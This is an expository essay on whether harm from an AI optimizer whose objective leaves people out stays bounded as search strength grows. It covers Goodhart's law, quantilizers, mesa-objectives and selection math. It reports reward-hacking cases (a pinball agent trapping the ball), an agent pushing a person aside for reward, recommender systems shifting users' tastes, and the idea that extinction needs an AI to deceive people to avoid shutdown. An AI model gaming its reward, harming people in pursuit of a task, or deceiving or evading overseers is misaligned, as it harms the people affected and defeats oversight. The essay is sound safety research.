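# Whether side-effect harms from AI stay bounded as optimization power grows

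## An optimizer that leaves people out of its objective

Side-effect harm is damage that an AI system causes to people when its objective neither rewards nor penalizes the damage and the damage does not help raise its score. Some proposals for safer AI would give a system a purely technical goal, such as proving theorems or designing machines, and keep information about people out of it. One hope is that such a system could hurt people only by accident, and that the accidents would not get much worse as the system got better at its task.

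### Search, objectives and proxies

An optimizer is a process that searches a set of options for one that scores high on some measure, called its objective. A route planner that compares thousands of roads by travel time is an optimizer. So is the training procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its error. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) decide whether something is an optimizer by how it works inside rather than what it achieves. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. They say image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, because training optimizes them but they run no search of their own.

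A trained network can also run a search itself, and its search objective may differ from the one its developers wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. After training, it might head for doors or for anything red. So a written objective that leaves people out doesn't determine what the finished system will search for. Side effects arise even when the two objectives match, and that case is simpler to start with.

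Most objectives are proxies that only approximate what people want. A school, for example, wants its pupils to learn but measures their test scores. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal once somebody optimizes for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write that the effect matters more as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why they think it is especially important for AI. They distinguish four mechanisms, including extremal Goodhart, in which very high scores occur only in conditions unlike those where anyone checked the proxy.

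The last basic term is the human model: information inside an AI system that lets it predict what people want, believe or do. A chatbot trained on human writing has an enormous one. A program that has only ever handled fluid mechanics and steel prices has close to none. (Not quite none, since the price of steel is itself a record of what people want.)

### A plant on a river

Suppose a company wants to build a power plant beside a river. The plant has to get rid of waste heat, and the cheapest way is to use river water. A program calculates the cost of building and running each design in a library of about a million complete designs, then returns the cheapest one that delivers the required power. It has good models of pumps, pipes and turbines, but its objective doesn't include the temperature of the river downstream or the people who live there.

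Such a program will tend to return designs without cooling towers, because towers cost money and add nothing to the score. If the plant sheds two gigawatts of heat into a river carrying 200 cubic metres of water a second, the river warms by about 2.4 degrees Celsius once the water has mixed. In a drought that cuts the flow to a quarter, the river warms by nearly ten degrees. Fish die, and the people who catch them for a living lose their income. A town downstream may find algae in its drinking water.

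The program is an indifferent optimizer, meaning its objective has no term, positive or negative, for what happens to people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read research agenda, argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", and that an agent optimizing it might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on its task. If a tower costs one dollar more than the alternative, the program leaves out the tower. The agenda also argues that side effects should be expected to be bad on average, because the world already partly reflects what people prefer, so a disturbance is more likely to take something away from them than to add something.

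An argument about accidents does not automatically cover two other kinds of harm. Instrumental harm is damage that an optimizer causes because doing so helps it reach an objective that does not mention people, as when a design drains the town's reservoir for coolant. Adversarial harm comes from a search that takes people's defences into account and gets around them, as when a program works out the inspectors' timetable and releases the hottest water on their days off.

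Side-effect harm can be hard to tell apart from instrumental harm, since warming the river also saves the company money. One way to distinguish them is to ask what would happen to the score if the people concerned escaped the damage. If the fish and the town were immune to warm water, the plant would cost the same, so that damage is a side effect. If the town kept its reservoir, the plant would lose its coolant, so taking the reservoir is an instrumental harm.

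Such a program can also become "more powerful" in two senses. Optimization power is how strongly the search selects, measured in bits. Finding an outcome in the best fraction q of the options takes log₂(1/q) bits, so picking one of the best 1,000 designs in a million takes about 10 bits and picking the very best takes about 20. Each further bit halves the set of acceptable designs. Reach is the range of options and world states that the optimizer can bring about. A program that chooses among pumps in a catalogue has little reach, however many bits it applies, but it would have a great deal if it could also order a dam, buy the land upstream or rewrite the plant's control software, even with a fairly weak search. People who discuss "more capable AI" usually don't distinguish between the two, and harm may respond to them quite differently.

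### Where the question came from

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked AI safety researchers to put more effort into systems that work well without modelling people. Much of the field was then moving the other way. Because human values are hard to write down, researchers wanted AI systems to learn them from what people say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant saw two main dangers in this approach.

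The first concerns audits. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and the plans look sensible and come with supporting arguments. If the system has no human model, a plan that looks good to the reviewers is fair evidence of a good plan. If the system does model people, it may have found a plan that suits the reviewers, and the review is weaker evidence to the extent that bad plans that look good are easier to produce than good ones. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They acknowledge that some of the problem remains without human models, because developers who keep rejecting and debugging flawed systems also slowly select for flaws they don't notice. They think this pressure is much weaker than that of a search with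 the reviewers' judgment built into it.

The second danger is bugs. Suppose a programmer gets the sign of the objective wrong, so that the system minimizes what it ought to maximize. A puzzle solver with that bug would be bad at puzzles, but a system built around an accurate model of human preferences would aim at what people most want to avoid. A good psychological model could also help a system manipulate people, since it helps with finding the mistakes they will make and the loopholes they will overlook. And if a system represents people's values and acts on them, outsiders can gain by threatening those values. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that "the very worst outcomes seem more likely" with human modelling, because those outcomes depend on information about people.

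The post compares two kinds of system, but it does not claim that the harm from a system without a human model is bounded. It introduces its conclusion about bugs with the words "whatever the risk", which leaves the size of the risk open, and it describes its arguments as not intended to be decisive. It also lists a drawback of its own proposal, which is that explicit specifications of a task usually leave out things that people care about. The river is one of those things, so this drawback is a reason to doubt that the harm is bounded.

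The usual example of an AI without a model of humans is one that works only on science and engineering, sometimes called "STEM AI". Its developers would train it on abstract technical problems and try to exclude everything else. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a similar AI that is very good with material objects and technology but that its designers keep from modelling minds beyond an approved level of detail. The article presents this as one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer to build while leaving it useful enough to matter, but warns that most of the other problems of controlling it would remain. A commenter on the page doubts that anyone would accept so large a loss of usefulness, and suspects that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people already has something deeply wrong with it.

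People are hard to leave out entirely, even in a more recent version, the "Engineer AI" of *AI and World Models* (2026). It can only create engineering devices, including computer programs. With each device it produces a theory simple enough to work with, and the theory and tests together prove that the device is safe. Ordinary software without AI can check the proofs. But the system needs a model of the world for those proofs, and it needs what the paper calls a common ground, a stock of shared understanding, to discuss the requirements with its user. This common ground is a modest human model. The proofs also cover only the safety properties that somebody asked for. An Engineer AI could prove that the plant's pipes will never burst and still send the hot water into the river, if nobody had listed the river among the requirements.

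### What "bounded" could mean

The question, then, is this: as search gets stronger, does the harm that an indifferent optimizer does to people stay near its ordinary level?

"Ordinary" is usually defined by the base distribution, the spread of options that would turn up without any optimization. For the plant, this could be the designs that competent engineers would have drawn up anyway, or random draws from the million in the library. The choice matters because if the library is full of leaky, badly sited plants, a program that stays near the library's average will still choose leaky, badly sited plants. Let h(b) be the average harm done by the designs that survive b bits of selection, so that h(0) is the ordinary level. The question is how h(b) changes as b grows.

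"Bounded" needs an even more careful definition, because harm is always bounded in the mathematical sense. No optimizer can do worse to people than cause the loss of everyone. That limit is not reassuring, since harm could rise all the way to it. A person might mean at least four other things by "bounded."

- *No growth.* h(b) stays close to h(0) however large b becomes. The cheapest plant in a million warms the river about as much as a typical one does.
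- *Growth slower than the benefit.* Harm may rise, but each further bit of search adds more benefit than harm.
- *A tolerable ceiling.* Someone names an acceptable level of harm in advance, and h(b) never passes it.
- *No catastrophe.* Someone names a threshold, such as a million deaths or the collapse of a country, and the chance of harm on that scale stays negligible.

Of the four readings, the no-growth reading is closest to the original hope and strictest about the shape of the curve. But it is only as reassuring as the base distribution, for the reason just given.

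Cost-benefit analysis suggests reading "bounded" as "growing more slowly than the benefit." This reading can be expressed in the notation of *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), where the true goal G equals the proxy M plus a discrepancy ξ, and optimization means looking only at cases where M exceeds a rising cutoff m. For the plant, let M be the money saved and ξ the damage along the river, counted as a negative number. In the "strong" case, the expected value of G falls as the cutoff rises, so the damage is outgrowing the savings. In the "weak" case, M and G stop being correlated, and further optimization doesn't help reach the goal. In the "no Goodhart" case, the proxy stays informative and G climbs towards its maximum, so a proxy may remain useful even under heavy optimization. But G can rise steadily while the harm grows large. If every extra bit of search saves the company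 ten million dollars and does one million dollars' worth of damage downstream, G keeps rising while the people on the river become worse off at every step. The calculation also assumes that a lost livelihood and a cheaper pump can both be priced in the same terms, which many people would dispute.

A tolerable ceiling avoids this, since it limits the harm itself. It also gives some protection against catastrophe. By Markov's inequality, if the average harm is at most C, the chance of harm as large as T is at most C/T. For example, if a plant's expected death toll, including rare disasters, never exceeds ten, the chance that it kills a million people is at most one in 100,000. But a low chance of catastrophe doesn't guarantee a low average harm, because a system that reliably stays below the catastrophe threshold could do damage just short of it every time.

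The protection depends on the true average, which nobody observes. If one plant in 50,000 kills a million people, the true average is at least 20 deaths per plant, yet the first thousand plants will most likely run without a disaster and the recorded average will look excellent. The total number of expected deaths allowed also grows with the number of plants. With 100,000 plants, a ceiling of ten expected deaths each still allows, on average, one disaster that kills a million people.

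## The argument that indifference keeps harm small

The hope that harm stays near its ordinary level applies only to side effects. Few people would dispute that a search that works around people's defences should do more damage as it gets stronger. The argument therefore needs a way to tell the kinds of harm apart. One test is to ask whether the score would change if people escaped the damage. If it wouldn't, the harm is a side effect. If it would, the test doesn't show whether the harm is instrumental or adversarial.

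### One test for three kinds of harm

Asking whether the plan changes when people change their defences separates all three. Suppose the people in danger find a way to protect themselves, the optimizer is accurately informed of this, and the search runs again.

If the program chooses the same plan after people defend themselves, the harm was a side effect. For example, a town on the river can install filters against algae without changing which power plant is cheapest. If the plan changes because people now hold back something it needed, the harm was instrumental, as when a town guards its reservoir and the program looks for coolant elsewhere. If the new plan gets past the defence, say by draining the reservoir while the guards sleep, the harm is adversarial.

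Here, a defence is a measure that only stops the damage from reaching people. Blocking the plant's outlet pipe also removes the plant's way of shedding heat, and a fine for hot water makes the company pay for heating the river. Almost any plan would change in response to either measure, so we can learn little about the original harm from that change.

Suppose a factory's managers know that its smoke makes the neighbours ill. If every home nearby had perfect air filters, production would go on as before, so the illness is a side effect, even though the managers could prevent it. Their knowledge affects how much blame they deserve, but it doesn't mean the factory is trying to harm the neighbours. If inspectors then put up an air monitor and the managers start venting smoke on the side without one, the harm becomes adversarial, because the managers are now working around people's protection.

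Other classifications depend on what the AI knew. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. They call a harm a "mistake" if the AI did not know that its outputs would have harmful consequences its developer didn't intend, and "misalignment" if it did know. If an AI ran the factory knowing that the smoke would make the neighbours ill, and its developer hadn't intended the illness, they would call the harm misalignment, even though it would still be a side effect.

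Clearing a forest where families live to make farmland can cause both side-effect and instrumental harm. The farmer would still clear the forest if the families could stay healthy and well fed without it, so their hunger is a side effect. If they could keep the land, the farmer would have to plant somewhere else, so their loss of the land is an instrumental harm. The test therefore applies to each harm separately, not to the plan as a whole.

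A hunter who wants only deer responds to wary deer by coming at dawn and staying downwind, which makes the harm adversarial. A hunter who just wants meat might switch to boar, so the deer could end the harm by becoming troublesome enough. Both hunters also harm eagles as a side effect, when the eagles swallow lead shot from the carcasses. The deer hunter isn't an indifferent optimizer, because this hunter's objective mentions deer, but the two hunters differ mainly in whether they accept a substitute. An indifferent optimizer that needs something only people have has no substitute, so it is in much the same position as the deer hunter.

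### The argument at full strength

The argument concerns side-effect harm and has four premises.

1. The objective has no term for people.
2. Search raises only what the objective scores.
3. Whatever the objective does not score varies among the selected designs as it does among unselected ones.
4. Unselected designs do limited damage.

It follows that harm stays near its ordinary level, however strong the search becomes.

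The argument is appealing because it holds for features unrelated to the score, such as paint colour. Suppose each of the million designs in the power-plant library specifies a colour for the turbine hall, a tenth of the halls are green, and all paint costs the same. The cheapest design then has a one-in-ten chance of having a green hall, and so does the cheapest design in a library of a billion. Thirty bits of selection for low cost don't change the odds, because colour doesn't affect cost. If harm to people is also independent of the score, its average stays exactly the same under selection, which is easy to prove. It is harder to show that harm is independent of the score. River temperature, for example, isn't, because cooling towers cost money.

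*Thoughts on Human Models* also supports the argument by noting that a bug that reverses an objective's sign does less damage if the objective is about puzzles than if it is about human welfare. Kumar and Garrabrant also consider a bug that makes a system meant for a limited task optimize without limit, and they would prefer that such a system pursue something abstract like puzzles. Unlimited puzzle solving still isn't safe, though, because more computers solve more puzzles, and computers need land and electricity.

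Another consideration is that a side effect does not dodge a fix. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, borrow a distinction from computer security. A safe system withstands natural behaviour, while a secure one also withstands people who are trying to break it. If a program makes users type out a confirmation before it deletes their files, accidents become less likely, but a vandal simply types the confirmation. Much everyday protection is of this kind, such as guard rails and warning labels. A fence with one gap in a hundred metres will keep in most cows that wander up to it at random, but it won't keep out a fox that walks its whole length. So people can get by with imperfect defences against a side effect, and a filter on a chimney goes on working because smoke doesn't look for another way out. (A search that runs again after the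 fix may still find a new route to the same damage.)

### Ignorance, deception and Shah's estimate

A system that knows nothing about people is also badly placed to deceive them. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, made a version of this point in an interview that AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). An interviewer described an AI that just makes paperclips and never models human behaviour, and Shah replied that people would notice and turn it off. An AI that caused human extinction would usually have to deceive people first, which would require a model of them.

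This reply gives a reason to expect that people will stop the harm, not that the harm will stay at its ordinary level. If a system does damage at rate r and people take time t to notice and shut it down, the total damage is about r × t. A stronger search could raise r, and t depends on how visible the harm is. Dead fish float to the surface within days, but a chemical that raises cancer rates may take decades to attract attention. Some damage also continues after the system is off.

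It is also hard to keep an AI ignorant of people. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. It also suggests that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video, so the argument from ignorance does not apply to today's chatbots. And a system does not always need a model of humans to get past their defences. A program that understands steel could break open a locked sluice gate without knowing anything about the people who locked it.

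In the interview, Shah gave an "extremely rough" guess of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by adversarially optimizing against people, even if the people then working to protect the long-term future did nothing more. This was Shah's own impression, before taking other researchers' opinions into account.

Shah's estimate covers only extinction, and only by one route. According to a note in the AI Impacts transcript, Shah was considering only AI systems that try to optimize for goals that aren't ours, not other ways AI might threaten human survival. So the estimate doesn't cover poisoned rivers, or a disaster that kills a million people. It also leaves out a gradual loss of control, in which people hand the running of the economy to AI systems until they no longer have much say in it. Shah called that possibility "effectively an x-risk", meaning a threat to humanity's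 whole future, and thought it could happen without any deception.

Rohin Shah's 90% estimate didn't rest on indifference either. His main reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually, so that smaller failures would come first and researchers would fix the underlying problems. About five months later, he summarized the conversation in a newsletter and wrote that most of his optimism came from expecting warning signs that researchers wouldn't ignore, and from the weakness of the arguments for disaster. If AI instead jumped suddenly from below human level to far above it, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, though with much more uncertainty than his other figures. The difference between roughly 10% and 70% depends on whether people have time to react.

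### Who holds the stronger claim

These views support a comparative claim, that an indifferent system is less dangerous than a hostile one. Kumar and Garrabrant think this is true of the very worst outcomes. Shah and colleagues take a similar view of severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. They argue that without an adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing should work about as well on an AI's mistakes as on human ones. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, so they leave mistakes out of their plan.

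Neither pair of claims implies that harm stays flat as the search gets stronger. Shah and colleagues list better AI capabilities as one remedy for mistakes, so some harms might even fall. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. A more capable agent would probably check the line first, since a power cut counts as a failure at its task. But a more capable plant-design program would be no more likely to check the river, because harm to the river isn't a failure at its task.

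The plant program's harm may not even count as a mistake in their scheme. They treat a flawed reward function as a source of misalignment, and an objective that omits the river is arguably flawed. But they also class harm as a mistake when it depends on facts that nobody gave the system, and the program has no data on the river. Their reassurance about mistakes may therefore not apply to the case the argument is about.

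Farquhar and colleagues come closest to formally defending the stronger claim. They study "delicate" conditions, which are hard to write an objective for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be one. They show how to train an agent so that it gains nothing by influencing such a condition. The agent may still influence it by accident, so they also require the condition to be "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a condition to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

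If people's lives were stable in this sense, an indifferent optimizer would be fairly safe. But Farquhar and colleagues do not prove that any particular condition is stable, so on this evidence the claim that harm doesn't grow is mostly an assumption. One bad outcome can show that a condition is unstable, whereas they describe evidence of stability as "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". They find it most reasonable to assume stability for things that can be isolated and for things that already withstand competitive pressure, as political opinions do. A river that has never received two gigawatts of waste heat fits neither description. They also note that several earlier safety methods relied on stability without acknowledging it.

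### How much damage ordinary designs do

The premise that unselected designs do limited damage looks like the safest of the four, and it has held up well for harms on the scale of human extinction. Shah and colleagues write that standard engineering practice has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they add that this is partly because they set a high bar for what counts as severe.

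The record is much worse for harms below that threshold. The Banqiao dam in China collapsed during a typhoon in 1975, and the disaster killed tens of thousands of people. Gas from a pesticide factory in Bhopal killed thousands in 1984. Road traffic kills more than a million people every year. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators around 1930 because the gases weren't flammable or poisonous, and chemists discovered only after more than forty years that they could destroy the ozone layer. An AI system whose harm stayed at this ordinary level would be consistent with the argument but could still do enormous damage.

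If AI also makes plants cheaper to design, companies may build more of them, and total damage will grow with their number. Shah and colleagues would probably call much of this "structural" risk, meaning harm that many parties cause together and that changing one system's behaviour would not have prevented. They consider such risks much harder for an AI developer to address.

A deeper problem is what "unselected" means. A random arrangement of pipes and valves harms almost nobody because it does almost nothing. Once the program requires a certain output of power, it is choosing among machines that handle large amounts of energy, which can kill people if it escapes. The ordinary level of harm must therefore come from designs that work. The engineers who drew the designs in the library had building codes, licences and neighbours in mind, so they left out plants that would poison the town, whether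 or not the program's objective mentions poison.

The library's designs do only modest harm partly because they were selected on people's behalf. A program that chooses from the library inherits that protection, but one that generates its own designs from physics alone doesn't. This puts the premise in tension with the aim of leaving people out, because the more human knowledge developers remove from a system, the less reason they have to expect its starting designs to be as harmless as those of human engineers.

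### Objections to the other premises

The premise that the objective has no term for people may be false for two reasons. A trained system may search for something other than its written objective, like the maze agent that learned to head for red things when its developers wanted it to head for doors. Some tasks are also about people. Kumar and Garrabrant's own example, a city's transit system, is hard to specify without some model of the passengers.

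A more direct objection to the premise that search raises only what the objective scores is that search also raises whatever *helps* the score. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points, although its reward includes nothing about people.

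They explain the result with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to the agent's score. The person's position lies on such a chain because it decides whether the short path is open. Leaving people out of the objective removes only the direct arrow from people to the score, so this chain remains.

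Their remedy removes the instrumental harm but not the side effect. They calculate the score as if the person had stayed on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. But when they gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which was now open.

The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* sets out to explain why an AI indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. If that is right, indifference would keep harm small only in systems too weak or too confined to gain anything from harming people.

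The remaining premise is that whatever the objective leaves out varies as it does among unselected designs. This can fail even when a system gains nothing from doing harm. For example, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the articles a reader finds most interesting might also be the ones that would radicalize that reader. A system that picks interesting articles would then radicalize people without having any incentive to do so.

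The researchers also simulated a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users grow more interested in topics they see, and those who get good recommendations visit more often. Several versions of the recommender compete, and copies of the best periodically replace the worst, which favours versions that make their users' tastes more predictable. When the researchers removed the incentive to change tastes, tastes drifted less, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate.

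But the drift did not stop. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster, because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics again and again. Here the base distribution is the random recommender, and the unscored quantity moved further from its ordinary level as the system improved at its task. The researchers wrote the shifting tastes into the simulation, so it can't show how strongly real readers would respond, and a change of taste isn't always a harm. But the drift needed only a link between the behaviour that raised the score and the behaviour that changed the users. The power plant has the same kind of link, since leaving out the cooling tower both lowers the cost and warms the river.

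## How harm responds to stronger selection among fixed options

Suppose the plant program keeps its library of a million designs, and only the strength of its search changes. A weak search checks ten designs and returns the cheapest, while a strong one checks all one million. Whether the strong search does more harm depends on how harm varies with cost across the library.

### Bits and best-of-N search

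Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the practice of measuring search strength in bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) weights each outcome by how likely it would be without optimization, so the "best fraction q" is a share of the total weight, which isn't always the same as a share of the number of options. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, but the measure still gives "a stronger search" a definite meaning.

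The number of bits depends on the baseline. Suppose that for every design the engineers kept in the library, they had discarded 999 drafts that were more expensive than the cheapest plant. That plant is then a 20-bit result relative to the library and a 30-bit result relative to the drafts, but it warms the river by the same amount either way. A claim about how much harm each bit adds therefore means little without a stated base distribution, which for the plant program is the library.

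The simplest way to apply a given number of bits is best-of-N search, which draws N options at random from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, a fraction 1/(N+1) of the base distribution scores higher than the winner, so this applies roughly log₂N bits, and each further bit requires twice as many draws. A cleverer program might find an equally cheap plant with far fewer evaluations, but by this measure it would apply the same number of bits.

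Bits measure how rare a result is, which can differ greatly from how hard it is to get. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks that both require printing ten million binary digits. In one, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. In the other, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as an audio file. Many more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, though the task is much harder.

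Bits also don't measure reach, meaning how much of the world an AI can affect. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next flip. An ordinary flip achieves this half the time, so success is worth about one bit. But the AI might vaporize the coin and then enclose the sun in solar collectors to power checks that the coin is really gone. Conversely, a brilliant mind stored on a disk with no connection to the outside world can't affect anything. Strengthening the search over a fixed library of options adds bits without adding reach.

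### When harm is unrelated to the score

Let C = h(0) be the ordinary level of harm, meaning the average harm of the designs in the library. If harm is unrelated to cost, the cheapest designs also do an average harm of C. In symbols, if the harm H is independent of the score S, then E[H | S ≥ s] = E[H] = C for every cutoff s.

In this case, the premise about unscored features holds exactly. Stronger selection leaves the whole distribution of harm unchanged, including its average, so the chance of a disaster stays the same.

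If we only care about average harm, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the designs at each level of cost have average harm C. Zero correlation between cost and harm is not enough. Suppose costs follow a bell curve, and a design's harm equals the square of its distance from the average cost, measured in standard deviations. The most expensive plants might be enormous dams, and the cheapest might skimp on everything. Cost and harm have zero correlation, because harm rises equally on both sides of the average cost. But on average, the cheapest of 1,000 random designs does more than ten times as much harm as a typical design drawn at random, and the cheapest of a million does about 24 times as much.

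### The worst case

The average harm over the library is a weighted average of the harm in the selected part and the harm in the rest. If the program keeps the top fraction q, then

C = q × (average harm in the top fraction) + (1 − q) × (average harm in the rest).

Harm can't be negative here, so the last term is at least zero, and the average harm in the top fraction is at most C/q. Selection of b bits has 1/q = 2^b, so h(b) ≤ C × 2^b. The limit is about 1,000 times the ordinary harm at 10 bits and about a million times at 20 bits. Best-of-N search has a similar limit, because the winner's harm can't exceed the combined harm of all N designs drawn, which averages N × C.

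Harm can reach this limit. Suppose one design in a library of a million would kill a million people and the others would kill nobody, so the average is one death per design. A random pick almost certainly kills nobody. But if the lethal design is the cheapest, a program that searches the whole library for the cheapest design will always pick it.

The same argument applies to the chance of a disaster. If a fraction p of the base distribution is disastrous, then at most p/q of the selected options are. With 20 bits of selection, a one-in-a-billion risk could rise to about one in a thousand.

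The limit is tighter if people also know how widely harm varies. When the harms in the library have standard deviation σ, the average harm in the top fraction q exceeds C by at most σ × √((1 − q)/q). This limit grows with the square root of 1/q, so 20 bits allow an increase of about 1,000 standard deviations instead of a million times C. The two limits agree in the example of the lethal design, where the standard deviation is about 1,000 deaths, almost all of it due to a single plant, so 1,000 standard deviations is about a million deaths.

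With a fixed library, harm also can't exceed that of the worst design in it. This limit may be low if the library contains only pumps, but it no longer applies once the program can generate new designs.

### Sampling from the top fraction on purpose

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the C/q limit into a rule for building safer systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the result. A maximizer takes the option with the highest score. Taylor's quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by expected score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, and its expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, it is at most 100 times.

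A quantilizer never chooses any option more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution would, so its expected harm is at most C/q however badly the objective is written. A rule that chooses some option more often than that can't guarantee this limit, because all of the harm could be in that one option. Taylor showed that, among the rules that guarantee a given limit on expected harm, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score.

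Suppose the savings in the library follow a bell curve. The cheapest of a million designs saves about 4.9 standard deviations more than an average one, and the worst-case limit on its harm is a million times C. A program that picks at random from the cheapest 1% saves a little over half as much, about 2.7 standard deviations, but its limit is 10,000 times lower, at 100 times C. Taking the cheapest of 100 random designs has the same limit but saves slightly less, about 2.5 standard deviations.

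A short post called *Another view of quantilizers* derives the same rule differently. It assumes that the score is roughly accurate on average over the base distribution, but that the errors could be anywhere. A cautious agent that assumes the errors are in the worst possible places should quantilize. A company is in this position if it has checked its cost estimates against ordinary plants but knows little about unusual ones.

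The guarantee limits expected harm to a multiple of the base distribution's, so it is useful only if the base distribution is safe. If ordinary plants cause an average of 0.01 deaths each, a 0.01-quantilizer causes at most one death on average, but if they cause an average of ten, the limit is 1,000. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person would be to take them, which would make strange plans rare, but that distribution would itself be a model of human behavior.

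The base distribution must also cover the whole decision. If a program quantilizes ten plants separately at q = 0.1, any particular combination of plants can become up to ten billion times as likely as before. If the harms add up, the total rises by at most a factor of ten. But ten plants that are individually tolerable may kill all the fish if they share a river. MIRI mentions repeated games as a setting where ordinary quantilizers do badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, under the assumption that costs are independent.

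Benefits that the score leaves out can also increase a quantilizer's possible loss. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the reward that the designers wrote down and an implicit reward that they didn't. Human demonstrations provide the base distribution, and their implicit reward averages at least −k. If the implicit reward can never be positive, the quantilizer loses at most k/q, which is the C/q limit again. If it can be as high as c, the possible loss grows by c × (1 − q)/q.

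A net average can hide serious harm because lives saved offset lives lost. Suppose half the power plants in a library would each save 1,000 lives by replacing coal, and the other half would each kill 1,000 people. The average net effect is zero, but if the harmful half is the cheaper half, one bit of selection for low cost is enough to produce an expected loss of 1,000 lives. Counting only deaths would have revealed the danger, with a base harm of 500 per plant. Carey showed that if the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

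Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the written reward was how far a simulated hopping robot leaned forward, while the real goal was to keep moving without falling. An ordinary reinforcement learner trained on that reward leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the learner on the real goal in all three games. They did substantially better than imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. Most of the protection in these games apparently came from staying close to what people had done.

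### Loose links between harm and score

The worst case requires the most harmful designs to be exactly the ones with the best scores, but the link is usually looser. Suppose that score and harm follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. A design whose score is one standard deviation above average then has an expected harm r standard deviations above average. Choosing the best-scoring of N designs therefore raises expected harm, in standard deviations, by r times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 3.24 for N = 1,000 and 4.86 for N = 1,000,000.

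If r = 0.1, the best of 1,000 designs does 0.32 standard deviations more harm than an average design, and the best of a million does 0.49 more. Searching 1,000 times as many options therefore increases the excess harm by only about 50%. This is perhaps the strongest case for bounded harm that doesn't assume full independence. Harm never stops growing, but it grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of bits of selection.

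A bell curve describes many harms poorly, though, because it gives almost no weight to disasters, whereas accidents range from a twisted ankle to the Bhopal gas leak. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of harm follows a bell curve, might fit better. Suppose each standard deviation multiplies harm by ten, and the correlation between score and the logarithm of harm is still 0.1. The best of 1,000 designs then does about twice the average harm, and the best of a million about three times. If the correlation is 0.5, they do more than 20 times and more than 140 times the average harm, respectively.

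| Best of N options | Bits (approx.) | Harm independent of score | Normal harm, r = 0.1 | Log-normal harm, r = 0.1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | C | C + 0.32σ | 2C | 1,000C |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | C | C + 0.49σ | 3C | 1,000,000C |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | C | C + 0.61σ | 4C | 1,000,000,000C |

How harm responds depends partly on the library's tail dependence, the degree to which the top-scoring options are also the most harmful. It can be measured by taking the top fraction q of options by score and tracking what share of them also rank in the top fraction q by harm as q shrinks. In the worst case the share stays at 100%. If score and harm are independent, the share equals q, so it falls to zero. It also falls to zero, but more slowly, if they are jointly normal with a positive correlation below 1.

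The other feature is how much worse the worst options are than the typical ones. The normal and log-normal libraries can rank their designs in the same order, and so have the same tail dependence, but harm grows faster in the log-normal library because its rare terrible designs are much more harmful. The log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

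### What the heavy-tail theorems say about harm

Several mathematical papers study how the tails of distributions affect Goodhart's law. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the score as M = G + ξ, so the gap ξ has the opposite sign from the earlier plant example. M is still the money saved, and G, what people really want, is the money saved minus the damage to the river in dollars, so ξ is the damage.

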